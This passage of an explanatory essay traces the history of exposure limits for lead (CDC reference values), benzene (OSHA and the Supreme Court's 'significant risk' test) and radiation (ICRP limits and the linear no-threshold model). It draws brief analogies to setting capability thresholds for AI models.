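The choice of measure hardly affects the result for the whole sample. All four measures showed a clear loss, and two showed a slightly larger one than the measure the team chose. Leaving out Rochester lowered the main estimate only from 2.70 points per logarithmic unit to 2.36. Ernhart's objections are stronger against the very steep slope below 7.5. Only 34 children remain in that group without Rochester, and even with Rochester included, the confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.71 to 5.16 points per microgram.

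In 2019 Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues published an *Erratum* that corrected two mistakes in the Boston data. They had used scores from only part of the IQ test, and an arithmetic error had made some of the blood lead values 2 µg/dL too high. The corrections barely changed the results. The estimated loss at 10 µg/dL rose from 6.2 IQ points to 6.4, according to figures in Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020), *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*.

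Van Landingham and colleagues, who work for a consulting firm, reanalysed data on the same children. They allowed the effect of lead to vary with the mother's IQ, her education and the quality of the home, and concluded that these influences might exceed or obscure the effect of lead below 5 µg/dL. In one of their models, one extra point of maternal IQ more than offset the effect of 1 µg/dL of lead. This shows that lead matters less than family background to any one child's score, but a small effect can still be real, so it doesn't show that the estimate for lead is wrong. Some of their models also implied that better-educated mothers had less intelligent children, and they themselves called predictions at low doses questionable.

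Their comparison of curves matters more for setting a limit. They estimated a loss of 8.2 IQ points at 10 µg/dL with a logarithmic curve, but only 2.0 with a straight line. The estimate for the same children therefore differs fourfold depending on the curve the analyst assumes. Another independent reanalysis, looking at the full range of lead levels, supported a steeper loss at low levels, although it found that a straight line fit the data below 10 µg/dL well enough. It also found an association between lead and IQ among children whose levels had never exceeded 7 µg/dL. The evidence that 10 µg/dL was too high as a limit is much stronger than the evidence for any particular loss at 2 or 3.

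### A reference value instead of a level of concern

By 2012 the CDC's advisers had concluded that blood lead levels below 10 µg/dL harmed children's brains, hearts, immune systems and hormones. They recommended replacing the "level of concern" rather than lowering it, because the term implied that levels below it were safe, and nobody had found a safe level. The replacement was a *reference value* based on how much lead children have in their blood.

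The CDC takes this value from a national survey that tests the blood of a representative sample of Americans. It is the 97.5th percentile for children aged one to five, the level that only 2.5% of them reach or exceed. It was 5 µg/dL in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021. A child above it has more lead in their blood than almost all others of the same age, so there is probably a source of lead that someone can find and remove. Doctors should ask about the child's surroundings, give advice on nutrition and test again. Health departments can use the value to decide which neighbourhoods need help first.

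Ruckart and colleagues state that the reference value is "not a health-based standard or a toxicity threshold", and the CDC warns that a child whose level is below it may still be harmed. *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* (2013) used the data from the seven studies to estimate the lead level at which a child loses one IQ point. The cautious lower bounds on that estimate were about 0.1 to 1.0 µg/dL, well under the reference value.

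A limit of this kind falls when children's exposure falls, even if scientists learn nothing new about harm. Average blood lead in young American children dropped from 15.2 µg/dL in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011–2016, largely because lead had disappeared from petrol. If the CDC had used the same method in the late 1970s, the reference value would have been well above 15, and a typical child of that time would not have attracted attention. Kehoe also started from the typical level, and the CDC avoids his error only because it does not call that level safe.

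The number of children above the value is also a poor measure of progress, because each update brings it back to about 2.5% of children aged one to five, however much lead they have. The United States has around 20 million children of that age, so the count returns to about 500,000. When the CDC adopted the value of 5, ISHN's *Lead gets a new label from CDC* reported that the number needing follow-up would rise from under 100,000 to 450,000. In October 2026, WSOC TV's *National Lead Poisoning Prevention Week highlights health risks for children* cited a CDC figure of about 500,000 children with elevated levels.

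The last entries in the table should therefore be treated cautiously as evidence that old limits tend to be too high. The cuts from 60 to 10 came after studies found harm at lower and lower levels. In 2012 the CDC abandoned 10 because of new evidence of harm, but it took the figure of 5 from a survey of exposure. The move to 3.5 required no new evidence of harm.

An AI regulator could borrow the method by giving extra scrutiny each year to the most capable few per cent of models. It would not have to identify a safe level, and testers would know which models to examine first. But if all models became more dangerous together, the cutoff for extra scrutiny would rise too, so a relative rule could supplement a capability threshold but not replace it.

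A low reference value also requires precise laboratory measurements. In 2021 a laboratory could pass the federal proficiency test with an error of up to 4 µg/dL, which is more than the new reference value of 3.5 µg/dL. Ruckart and colleagues considered existing methods precise enough to measure the new value, but expected that some laboratories would need new instruments and that regulators might tighten the test.

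The CDC's advisers had wanted an update every four years, but the first one took nine, and the value has not changed since. *Testing a lead take-home intervention in the homes of lead-exposed construction workers* (Peters, 2026), published on 26 November, still gives 3.5 µg/dL as the federal reference value. Two children in the study's nine Boston-area households had blood lead levels above it. The highest result among the children was 27.1 µg/dL, which would not have called for action under the 1975 standard.

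## Benzene and the burden of proof for a lower limit

Doctors use the CDC's lead levels to decide when to act, so lowering the levels doesn't directly cost manufacturers anything. Benzene limits apply to workplace air, and an employer who exceeds one must pay for ventilation, protective equipment or a substitute. In the United States, industry can challenge a new limit in court before anyone enforces it. A regulator that wants a lower limit may therefore have to prove that the old one is dangerous, and the argument over that proof lasted a decade for benzene.

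Benzene is a liquid that evaporates easily. Manufacturers use it to make solvents, detergents and pesticides, and petrol contains a little of it. It can damage the bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells, and cause leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. Workplace limits are in parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour working day.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the legal limits in the United States. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publishes guidelines that have no legal force. Despite its name, the ACGIH has no formal ties to the government (Castleman and Ziem, 1988).

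| Year | ACGIH guideline (ppm) | US legal limit (ppm) | EU legal limit (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 100 | – | – |
| 1971 | 25 | 10 | – |
| 1987 | 10 | 1 | – |
| 1997 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| 2003 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.2 |

The guideline has fallen 5,000-fold since 1946. The 1946 figure comes from Occupational Health & Safety (2022), a trade magazine, and the two latest cuts come from Dodge (2025), in *The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists Reduces Its Threshold Limit Value*. The US legal limit has not changed since 1987, and the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still gives 1 ppm. Some activities, including fuel sales and oil drilling, remain under the older limit of 10 ppm, according to *Appendix F* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government institute that does research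 for OSHA.

### The attempt to reach 1 ppm

OSHA took its first benzene limit, 10 ppm, from an existing consensus standard. In 1974 NIOSH endorsed that level and wrote that compliance "should therefore prevent adverse effects". NIOSH knew of studies that linked benzene to leukaemia, but every known case had involved very high exposure. The Turkish shoemakers in one set of studies worked in air containing 150 to 650 ppm of benzene.

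As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, NIOSH changed its advice in August 1976. It now considered the proof that benzene caused leukaemia "conclusive" and recommended the lowest possible limit, though it still had no data on how the risk varied with the dose. NIOSH then proposed 1 ppm for practical reasons. This was about the lowest level that fairly simple instruments could detect, and outdoor air in some places already contained up to 0.5 ppm.

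In April 1977 NIOSH sent OSHA a report that seemed to supply the missing evidence. Infante and his colleagues had traced 748 people who worked in the 1940s at two Ohio plants making Pliofilm, a rubber-based film. Seven had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 1.4. The report put exposures at the plants mostly between zero and 15 ppm, close to the legal limit. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, but a court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect.

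The exposure figures were wrong. They came from a 1946 inspection of one plant after it had installed new ventilation, and only one of the seven dead had started work there after that. Five had worked at the other plant, where a 1948 survey found benzene levels well over 100 ppm, with peaks of up to 1,000. NIOSH's witnesses agreed that the study did not prove a fivefold risk at 10 to 15 ppm. The seven deaths were still strong evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but they were now little help in deciding where to set the limit.

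An AI developer could make the same mistake if poor elicitation leads it to underestimate the capabilities of a model that later helps someone do harm. The developer would then conclude that a weak model was enough to help, and might set its threshold too low.

OSHA issued a permanent limit of 1 ppm in February 1978 anyway. It no longer relied on Infante's exposure figures, because its policy on cancer-causing substances did not require them. OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone demonstrated one, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. This reversed the burden of proof in Kehoe's offer on leaded petrol, under which the product stayed on sale until somebody proved harm. Following the same reasoning as OSHA, a NIOSH witness said that once benzene was known to cause cancer, "exposure really is almost moot".

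Only one study suggested that benzene exposure below 10 ppm could cause leukaemia. Among 594 workers at Dow Chemical, researchers found three leukaemia deaths where they expected 0.2. The three workers had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and no worker with much heavier benzene exposure had died of leukaemia. Neither the researchers nor OSHA regarded the result as proof.

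### The Supreme Court and "significant risk"

The oil industry sued, and an appeals court struck down the rule. In July 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens argued in the leading opinion that the law required OSHA to provide "safe" workplaces, but that safe did not mean free of all risk, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car. Before lowering a limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a *significant risk* under the existing one and that the change would reduce it.

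Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to choose a number between these. OSHA did not need to calculate an exact probability, but it did need to show that a significant risk at 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not". Later regulators often treated one in a thousand as a benchmark, although only three of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the examples.

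The Court objected mainly that OSHA had not tried to estimate how large the risk was. It did not find that 10 ppm was safe. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Many of these workers breathed far less than 10 ppm. In the petrochemical industry's figures, 53 of the 60 workers exposed to more than 1 ppm were below 5 ppm. If risk rises in proportion to dose, a career at the 10 ppm limit would have carried at least twice the average risk, and so at least the 1 in 1,000 that Stevens gave as an example. OSHA might have met the test with its opponents' estimate, but it rejected the estimate because it distrusted the exposure data and thought that any added risk obliged it to act.

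There were good reasons to ask for more than proof that a substance could cause cancer. NIOSH had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens. Under OSHA's policy, each one that researchers confirmed would have required the lowest limit industry could survive, however few lives it saved. Costs also differed between industries. For each worker whose exposure fell, the benzene rule would initially have cost about $1,390 in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene. Justice Powell, who agreed with the result, argued that a regulator who ignores such differences achieves less safety overall, because money spent on small risks could have reduced larger ones.

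Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Benzene can take from 2 to more than 20 years to cause leukaemia, and the limit of 10 ppm was only a few years old, so nobody could yet have observed the effects of a career spent at between 1 and 10 ppm. *Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* quotes Stevens telling a lawyer at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

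Because evidence could be slow to arrive, Stevens suggested that OSHA keep collecting it below the limit. If OSHA set a limit of 5 ppm, it could still require air measurements and medical tests for workers exposed to less, and lower the limit if they were falling ill. The 1978 rule already had an *action level* of 0.5 ppm, half its 1 ppm exposure limit, at which employers had to begin regular measurements and medical examinations. An AI policy could likewise require more testing and closer monitoring well below a capability threshold, without first requiring proof that models at that level are dangerous.

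OpenAI restricted work with Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability, an approach closer to OSHA's cancer policy than to the Court's test. OpenAI's presumption was easier to defend than OSHA's because further tests answered the question in twenty-five days, so a mistake would have meant losing a few weeks of unrestricted work. With benzene, a wrong presumption in either direction could last for decades.

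### Putting a number on the risk

OSHA soon changed its general cancer policy to fit the decision. *Identification, Classification and Regulation of Potential Occupational Carcinogens* (1981) deleted the parts that had let OSHA regulate without considering whether a risk was significant. The Court had not demanded a calculation, but calculating the risk was the most obvious way to show that it was significant. For benzene, that meant going back to the Pliofilm workers and estimating how much benzene each of them had breathed.

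NIOSH (1985) described the method in testimony to OSHA. Researchers used old air samples to estimate the benzene concentration in each job over time, and combined the estimates with the workers' job histories. Multiplying the concentration by the years spent in a job gives a cumulative exposure in ppm-years. Forty years at 10 ppm and four years at 100 ppm both give 400 ppm-years.

*Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987), the finished analysis by Rinsky and colleagues, divided the number of leukaemia deaths among the workers by the number expected from ordinary death rates. A ratio of 1 means no excess.

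| Cumulative exposure (ppm-years) | Average over 40 years | Ratio in 1985 testimony | Ratio in 1987 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Under 1 ppm | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 40 to 199 | 1 to 5 ppm | 3.14 | 3.22 |
| 200 to 399 | 5 to 10 ppm | 17.57 | 11.86 |
| 400 or more | 10 ppm or more | 45.35 | 66.37 |

A worker who spent 40 years at the legal limit of 10 ppm would have been in the highest exposure group, where leukaemia killed about 66 times as many people as expected. OSHA had said in 1978 that this relation between dose and harm was impossible to establish.

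The individual ratios are very uncertain. For all the workers together, the ratio was 3.37 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.41). An interval that wide corresponds to only about nine deaths, so one or two deaths can greatly change the ratio for a single group. The pattern of rising risk is more convincing than any single ratio.

Past exposure also remained uncertain. Where no air samples existed, Rinsky and colleagues interpolated from the samples they had. If the workers breathed twice as much benzene as estimated, each ppm did about half as much harm as calculated. Using cumulative exposure also meant assuming that a short period of heavy exposure is as dangerous as a long period of light exposure with the same total. According to the Australian *Draft evaluation report WES benzene*, ACGIH later considered the hypothesis that benzene harms the bone marrow only once the dose reaching its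 cells passes a threshold. If that is correct, extrapolating from plants with hundreds of ppm would exaggerate the danger of 1 ppm.

OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, according to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016). If risk is proportional to dose, the old limit of 10 ppm would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000, a hundred times the risk Stevens gave as an example of a significant one. The estimate for 1 ppm relies much more on extrapolation, because the Pliofilm workers with less than 40 ppm-years had hardly any measurable excess.

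OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) finally cut the legal limit from 10 to 1 ppm and set a limit of 5 ppm for short exposures.

### The cost of the delay

Nicholson and Landrigan, in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated that benzene exposures above 1 ppm in the nine years after the first rule would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. They combined exposure data for 238,000 workers in seven types of job with risk estimates from three studies. About 9,600 of the workers were breathing between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 were breathing more than 10 ppm. Those 370 were already exposed above the existing limit of 10 ppm, so a lower limit would have helped them only if their employers had obeyed it.

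The three studies differ by a factor of about 3.5 in the number of deaths they imply at 10 ppm, but the final estimates differ by a factor of 16. Much of the uncertainty must therefore come from other assumptions, probably about how much benzene people breathed and for how long. Nicholson and Landrigan also assumed that harm is proportional to dose, so the toll would be smaller if benzene has a threshold within the range of these exposures. Their estimates would be higher if they had included deaths from lymphoma and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow.

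OSHA expected the 1978 rule to cost $266 million for equipment, about $200 million in the first year and $34 million in each later year. Over nine years that comes to about $740 million, or $25 million per death prevented at the low estimate of deaths prevented and $1.5 million at the high one. Both figures are somewhat too high because the equipment would have kept protecting people after 1987. A regulator could reasonably reject the rule at $25 million per death prevented but accept it at $1.5 million.

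Nicholson and Landrigan argue that the toll shows courts should accept strong evidence of a health risk even when it is incomplete. Their estimate only partly supports this. It uses an understanding of dose and risk that OSHA did not have, or at least did not offer, in 1978. The Court's decision also explains only some of the delay, since OSHA took another seven years to issue a new limit. But the new limit was 1 ppm, the same as in 1978. The better evidence strengthened OSHA's justification for the rule without changing the number, and workers kept breathing benzene while researchers collected that evidence.

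### Limits based on health and limits based on feasibility

A limit can be set at the level that should keep workers healthy, or at the lowest level that employers can achieve. OSHA set its 1 ppm limit the second way, and The Synergist calls it "feasibility limited". NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm. If OSHA's estimate of 10 deaths per 1,000 was right, the new limit still left workers with ten times the risk in Stevens's example. The choice of unit may also have mattered. The Synergist notes that a limit of 1 milligram per cubic metre, an equally round number, would have been three times as protective.

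ACGIH does not have to consider feasibility, so its guidelines are supposed to be based purely on health. Rappaport concluded in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility* that they had traditionally reflected levels thought achievable at the time. Benzene fits this description. According to NIOSH, the ACGIH guideline was still 10 ppm in 1993–94, although OSHA had already shown that industry could meet a limit ten times lower and had estimated a high risk of death at 10 ppm. A guideline based only on health should not have been weaker than a legal limit that took cost into account.

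The later cuts had a clearer basis in health. ACGIH adopted 0.5 ppm in 1997, reasoning that a worker exposed to that much would be no more likely to die of leukaemia than an unexposed one. Researchers then looked for milder damage, and in 2004 Lan and colleagues reported reduced blood cell counts in workers exposed to less than 1 ppm. ISHN's *Study benzene reduces cell count in workers* reported that outside experts called for a review of the US limit, while chemical and oil industry groups said they needed to analyse the study first. Dodge writes that newer studies of bone marrow damage at low exposures prompted ACGIH's cut to 0.02 ppm. As with lead, the evidence for a lower limit came partly from studying people who were not yet ill.

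A workplace that meets the US limit may not meet the new guideline, which is 50 times lower. Dodge also notes that workers' exposure to benzene has fallen in recent decades, so some employers may now be able to keep well below 1 ppm. A limit based on feasibility should fall as lower levels become achievable, but the US limit has not changed. OSHA tried to update hundreds of workplace limits at once and failed.

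The European Union is more open about the difference. *Directive (EU) 2022/431* (2022) acknowledges that scientists cannot identify a safe level for most carcinogens and that its limits leave a "residual risk". Because some industries would struggle to reach 0.2 ppm immediately, the directive set an intermediate limit of 0.5 ppm from April 2024 and a limit of 0.2 ppm from two years later. Employers who cannot replace benzene or enclose it must reduce exposure as far as is technically possible, even if they meet the limit. The European Commission must also assess whether a further cut is feasible.

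The history of benzene limits supports the claim that old limits tend to be too high, but the size of each cut doesn't reliably show how much researchers had learned about harm. The 1 ppm limit was based on what instruments could measure and factories could achieve, while the 0.02 ppm limit was based on studies of blood and bone marrow. AI developers could avoid this confusion by publishing two capability thresholds, one at which the risk alone would justify stronger safeguards and one at which they can currently apply them. Anthropic's policy already separates the measures it recommends for the whole industry from those it will commit to alone. If developers published both thresholds, outsiders could see how much risk each developer was accepting only because the safeguards were not ready or cost too much.

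## Radiation limits and the linear no-threshold model

OSHA assumed that no dose of benzene was safe but did not estimate how much harm a given dose would do, and it lost in the Supreme Court. Radiation regulators have made a similar assumption since the 1950s, but they quantify the risk. They also require employers to keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can, so a radiation limit does not imply that every dose under it is safe.

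Ionising radiation, such as X-rays and gamma rays, has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms and damage living cells. The gray measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The sievert adjusts this figure for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed. For whole-body exposure to X-rays or gamma rays, one gray equals one sievert. Ordinary doses are measured in thousandths of these units, milligrays (mGy) and millisieverts (mSv). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, puts the average American's dose at about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources. A flight across the United States adds about 0.035 mSv.

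### From a tolerance dose to a permissible dose

The first X-ray workers suffered burns, and many lost fingers. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose", an amount that a person could receive indefinitely without injury. He estimated that apparently healthy staff at several New York X-ray facilities received about a tenth of the dose that reddens the skin each month, and he divided this by ten for safety. In 1934 an international committee, the forerunner of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), recommended a tolerance dose equivalent to roughly 500 mSv a year.

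Mutscheller made much the same mistake with X-rays as Kehoe made with lead. He could detect burns, but not a cancer that would appear in a few workers decades later. By present estimates, two years at the 1934 level would give a worker about a 1 in 25 chance of dying of a cancer caused by the radiation. In a department of ten people, there would probably be no such death, and if one came twenty years later, nobody would connect it with X-rays.

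In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller reported that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies. Later experiments suggested that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold. After the Second World War, the American and international committees replaced the tolerance dose with a "permissible dose", one whose expected harm was small enough to accept. The annual limits then fell several times.

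| Year | Source of the limit | Workers (mSv per year) | Public (mSv per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | International committee | About 500 | – |
| 1950 | ICRP | About 150 | – |
| 1959 | ICRP | 50 on average | 5 |
| 1977 | ICRP | 50 | 5 |
| 1990 | ICRP | 20 on average over five years, at most 50 in any year | 1 |
| 1991 | United States | 50 | 1 |

In 1990, the ICRP cut its average dose limit for workers by a factor of 2.5. New calculations of the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and longer observation of the survivors had led it to more than triple its estimate of a worker's risk of fatal cancer per sievert, from 1.25% to 4%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the same evidence and the ICRP's new recommendation but kept its limit at 50 mSv. It now says in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule from July 2026, that it based this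 decision on its "regulatory experience".

### Three rules instead of one limit

In 1959 the ICRP advised keeping doses "as low as practicable". It later changed the wording to "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, and in 1977 it combined this rule with two others. Together they require that:

1. any exposure do more good than harm (*justification*);
2. doses be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account (*optimisation*);
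3. no individual's dose exceed the limit (*limitation*).

Shoe shops once X-rayed children's feet to check the fit. The dose might have been below any limit, but the benefit was too small to justify it. A hospital scan can easily be justified, but staff should still stand behind a screen if one is cheap. The limit protects individuals even when the total benefit of exposing them might outweigh the total harm. For example, it prevents a repair worker from taking a very large dose to spare hundreds of others a tiny one.

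The limits cover two kinds of harm. *Tissue effects*, such as skin burns, occur only after radiation has damaged many cells, so they have a true threshold and regulators can set a limit safely below it. Cancer is a *stochastic* effect, which means it occurs at random. A higher dose makes it more likely but not more severe. Regulators cannot always tell which kind a harm is. They long treated cataracts as a tissue effect with a known threshold, but the NRC says newer research suggests that any threshold is lower than they thought and that cataracts may be stochastic. The main US advisory body has recommended cutting the annual limit for the lens of the eye from 150 to 50 mSv. The NRC considers the findings preliminary and has not proposed a change.

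### The linear no-threshold model

The *linear no-threshold model* (LNT) assumes that the added risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose from zero upwards:

added lifetime risk = α × D

Here D is the total dose in sieverts, and α is the risk per sievert. For fatal cancer, α is about 0.05 for a population of all ages and 0.04 for adult workers. These values are already reduced to account for radiation seeming to do less harm per sievert when people receive it slowly.

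Suppose someone receives the public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years. The total is 70 mSv, or 0.07 sieverts, and the added risk is 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035, or 0.35%. About 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway, so this person's risk rises to 20.35%, the same figure Pappas reports from the NRC's proposal. At a tenth of the dose, the added risk would be 0.035%.

For workers, the same formula gives much larger risks. Someone who received 50 mSv a year for 45 years would accumulate 2.25 sieverts, for an added 9% risk of dying of cancer. That is ninety times the 1 in 1,000 that Justice Stevens gave as an example of a significant risk, and such a worker would pass 1 in 1,000 after six months. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a career at the limit would add about 20% to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer, presumably including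 cancers that patients survive. Very few workers receive nearly this much. When the ICRP defended the 50 mSv limit in 1977, it assumed that the average worker would receive about a tenth of it. The limit was never meant to provide acceptable protection by itself, so workers' safety depends heavily on whatever keeps doses well below it.

"Linear" and "no threshold" are separate claims. If harm rose along a curve from zero dose, there would be no threshold, but a linear formula would give the wrong risk at small doses.

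### Evidence from cells, survivors and workers

Radiation crosses tissue in separate tracks. At about 1 mGy of gamma rays, each cell nucleus receives one track on average. Below that dose, tracks hit fewer cells, but each track does the same damage to the cell it hits. A single track can break both strands of a DNA molecule, and a cell that repairs the break badly may take a step towards cancer. If each track has some small chance of starting a cancer, halving the number of tracks should halve the number of cancers. NRC staff concluded in a 2012 paper, which the NRC quotes in its proposal, that a threshold below which radiation causes no cancer would require either completely effective DNA repair at low doses or single tracks that do no harm.

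This argument shows how a very small dose could cause cancer, but not how often it does. The main evidence on frequency comes from the survivors of the atomic bombs. *Studies of the Mortality of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Ozasa et al., 2012) analysed about 86,600 people with estimated radiation doses. By 2003 nearly 11,000 had died of solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues. The paper attributed roughly 530 of these deaths to radiation. Its best estimate of the threshold was zero, although the smallest dose range with a statistically significant excess was 0 to 200 mGy.

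The ICRP considers the atomic bomb survivors' risk proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance and small biases can hide the effect. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. A 2017 analysis of new cancers among the survivors found a straight line for women but an upward curve for men, which implies less harm per unit of dose at low doses than at high ones.

*Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), a US National Research Council report known as BEIR VII, judged the evidence consistent with the linear no-threshold model. It estimated that a dose of 100 mSv would cause cancer in about 1 person in 100, compared with 42 in 100 from other causes. For solid cancers, the report divided the risk inferred from higher doses by 1.5, and it gave a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.3 for this divisor.

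The survivors received their doses almost instantly, while workers receive theirs over years. INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, was designed to measure the effect of slow exposure. The 2023 analysis by Richardson and his colleagues covered 309,932 workers, of whom 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). When the researchers included only doses below 100 mGy, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled, though it became less certain. If there were a threshold near 100 mGy, the association should have disappeared below it.

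The average worker had received only about 20 mGy, so an increase of 52% per gray means about 1% more deaths from solid cancer. A difference that small could arise if workers with higher doses smoked slightly more. INWORKS had no direct data on smoking, but excluding lung cancer changed the association only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain most of it. INWORKS is good evidence that slow exposure totalling less than 100 mGy can cause cancer, but it cannot show what happens at 1 or 2 mGy.

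### The additivity argument

Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto (1976), in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes and Their Implications for Low Dose Risk Assessment*, gave a theoretical reason to expect cancer risk to rise in a straight line with dose, even at doses too small to study. Some people get cancer without any unusual exposure. If a new agent adds to a process that already causes some of those cancers, they argued, the response at low doses will be linear under almost any model of how cancer develops.

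Suppose the probability of cancer depends on the total amount x of some kind of cellular damage, according to a function F(x). Ordinary life already causes an amount b, and a new agent adds d. The added risk is

F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ F′(b) × d

where F′(b) is the slope of the curve at the existing level. Any smooth curve looks straight if one examines a short enough piece of it, so as long as the slope at b is above zero, a small dose adds risk in proportion to its size.

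Suppose the risk from x units of damage is F(x) = x²/500, which is not a straight line, and ordinary life causes 10 units. The background risk is then 100/500, or 20%. Adding 0.1 units raises the risk by 0.402 percentage points, and adding 0.2 raises it by 0.808, almost exactly twice as much. Without background damage, 0.1 units would produce a risk of only 0.002%, and doubling the damage would quadruple the risk. A threshold at 5 units would make no difference to someone who already had 10, because any further damage would still add to their risk.

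The argument depends on the new agent adding to the same process that produces the background risk. If radiation caused cancer only by a separate route, the background process would not already have crossed any threshold on that route. Radiation seems likely to act through at least some of the same process, since it causes the same types of cancer that people get anyway, and the DNA breaks that lead to them also occur naturally. An AI model may similarly add to existing dangers, though whether AI risk has the same shape is a separate question.

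Even if the argument is right, it does not give the slope of the line. In the example, a study of people who received 10 extra units would find a risk of 80%, or 6 added percentage points per unit. The true slope for small doses is only 4, so a line drawn from the high dose to the background would overstate their harm by half. BEIR VII divided its estimate by 1.5 to allow for this kind of curvature. The slope at b could even be negative if a little extra damage made the body's defences work better, as some critics of the model believe it does.

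### Repair, adaptation and hormesis

Cells repair DNA constantly. Normal metabolism damages each cell's DNA thousands of times a day, while 1 mGy of X-rays breaks both strands in only about one cell in 25. Critics argue that the body can easily handle so little extra damage. Defenders reply that radiation tends to cause clusters of damage, which are harder to repair than the single faults that metabolism mostly causes.

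*Evidence for a lack of DNA double-strand break repair in human cells exposed to very low x-ray doses* (Rothkamm and Löbrich, 2003) gives some support to both sides. After about 1 mGy, many DNA breaks in cultured cells remained unrepaired for days, so repair seemed to work worse at very low doses. But when the cells were allowed to multiply, the number of breaks fell to the normal level, perhaps because damaged cells died, and a body that removes damaged cells may not need to repair them.

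Cells can also adapt to radiation. In 1984 Olivieri, Bodycote and Wolff exposed human white blood cells to a weak radioactive substance and then to a large dose of X-rays. These cells had fewer damaged chromosomes than cells that received only the large dose. The effect is real, but in later experiments it wore off within days and varied between donors. Nobody has shown that it reduces cancer in people who receive small doses over many years.

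Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, defends a stronger claim, called *hormesis*, that low doses of many harmful agents are beneficial. In 2001 he and Linda Baldwin searched more than 20,000 toxicology articles and found 668 dose-response relations suitable for testing it. Of these, 245 (37%) met their criteria for hormesis. Most other studies had too few low doses to test it, so hormesis may be common and often missed. But many of the measured effects were on traits such as growth or survival in plants and animals, and an agent that makes a plant grow faster could still cause cancer in a person.

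Calabrese also argues that Muller and other geneticists misrepresented the early evidence to establish the linear model. If he is right, regulators adopted the model for poor reasons, but that would not make the later studies of survivors and workers wrong.

In 2005 the French academies of sciences and medicine concluded in a joint report that the linear model might be a convenient tool for regulating doses above about 10 mSv but had no sound biological basis at low doses. They particularly objected to using it to estimate risks below 10 mSv. They cited evidence that cells repair damage and that the body removes damaged cells, as well as animal experiments, about 40% of which showed fewer cancers than usual at low doses. BEIR VII, first released a few months later, drew on much of the same research and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

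The two groups disagreed largely about how much evidence it should take to abandon the linear model. The French academies showed that cells respond differently to low and high doses, which makes it doubtful that cancer risk is strictly proportional to dose. To establish a threshold, they would have needed to show that these responses prevent every additional cancer at low doses. If the responses prevented nine in ten, risk would still rise in proportion to dose, but at a tenth of the rate.

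### What studies of low doses can detect

In the earlier example, people who receive 1 mSv a year for life have a 20.35% risk of fatal cancer instead of 20%. To distinguish this increase from chance, researchers would need to follow about 100,000 exposed and 100,000 unexposed people until death, even if the groups were otherwise identical. At 0.1 mSv a year, they would need about 10 million people in each group, because detecting an effect one-tenth the size requires a study 100 times as large. A larger study also wouldn't correct the error introduced if one group smoked slightly more.

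*NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, a professional body, as saying there are good data down to 100 mSv and "almost no data below that". INWORKS shows that he overstates the lack of data, but the public limit is only a hundredth of 100 mSv. The Million Person Study, which compares American workers' doses with their causes of death, could narrow the uncertainty. Little thinks finishing it would cost $5 million or $10 million.

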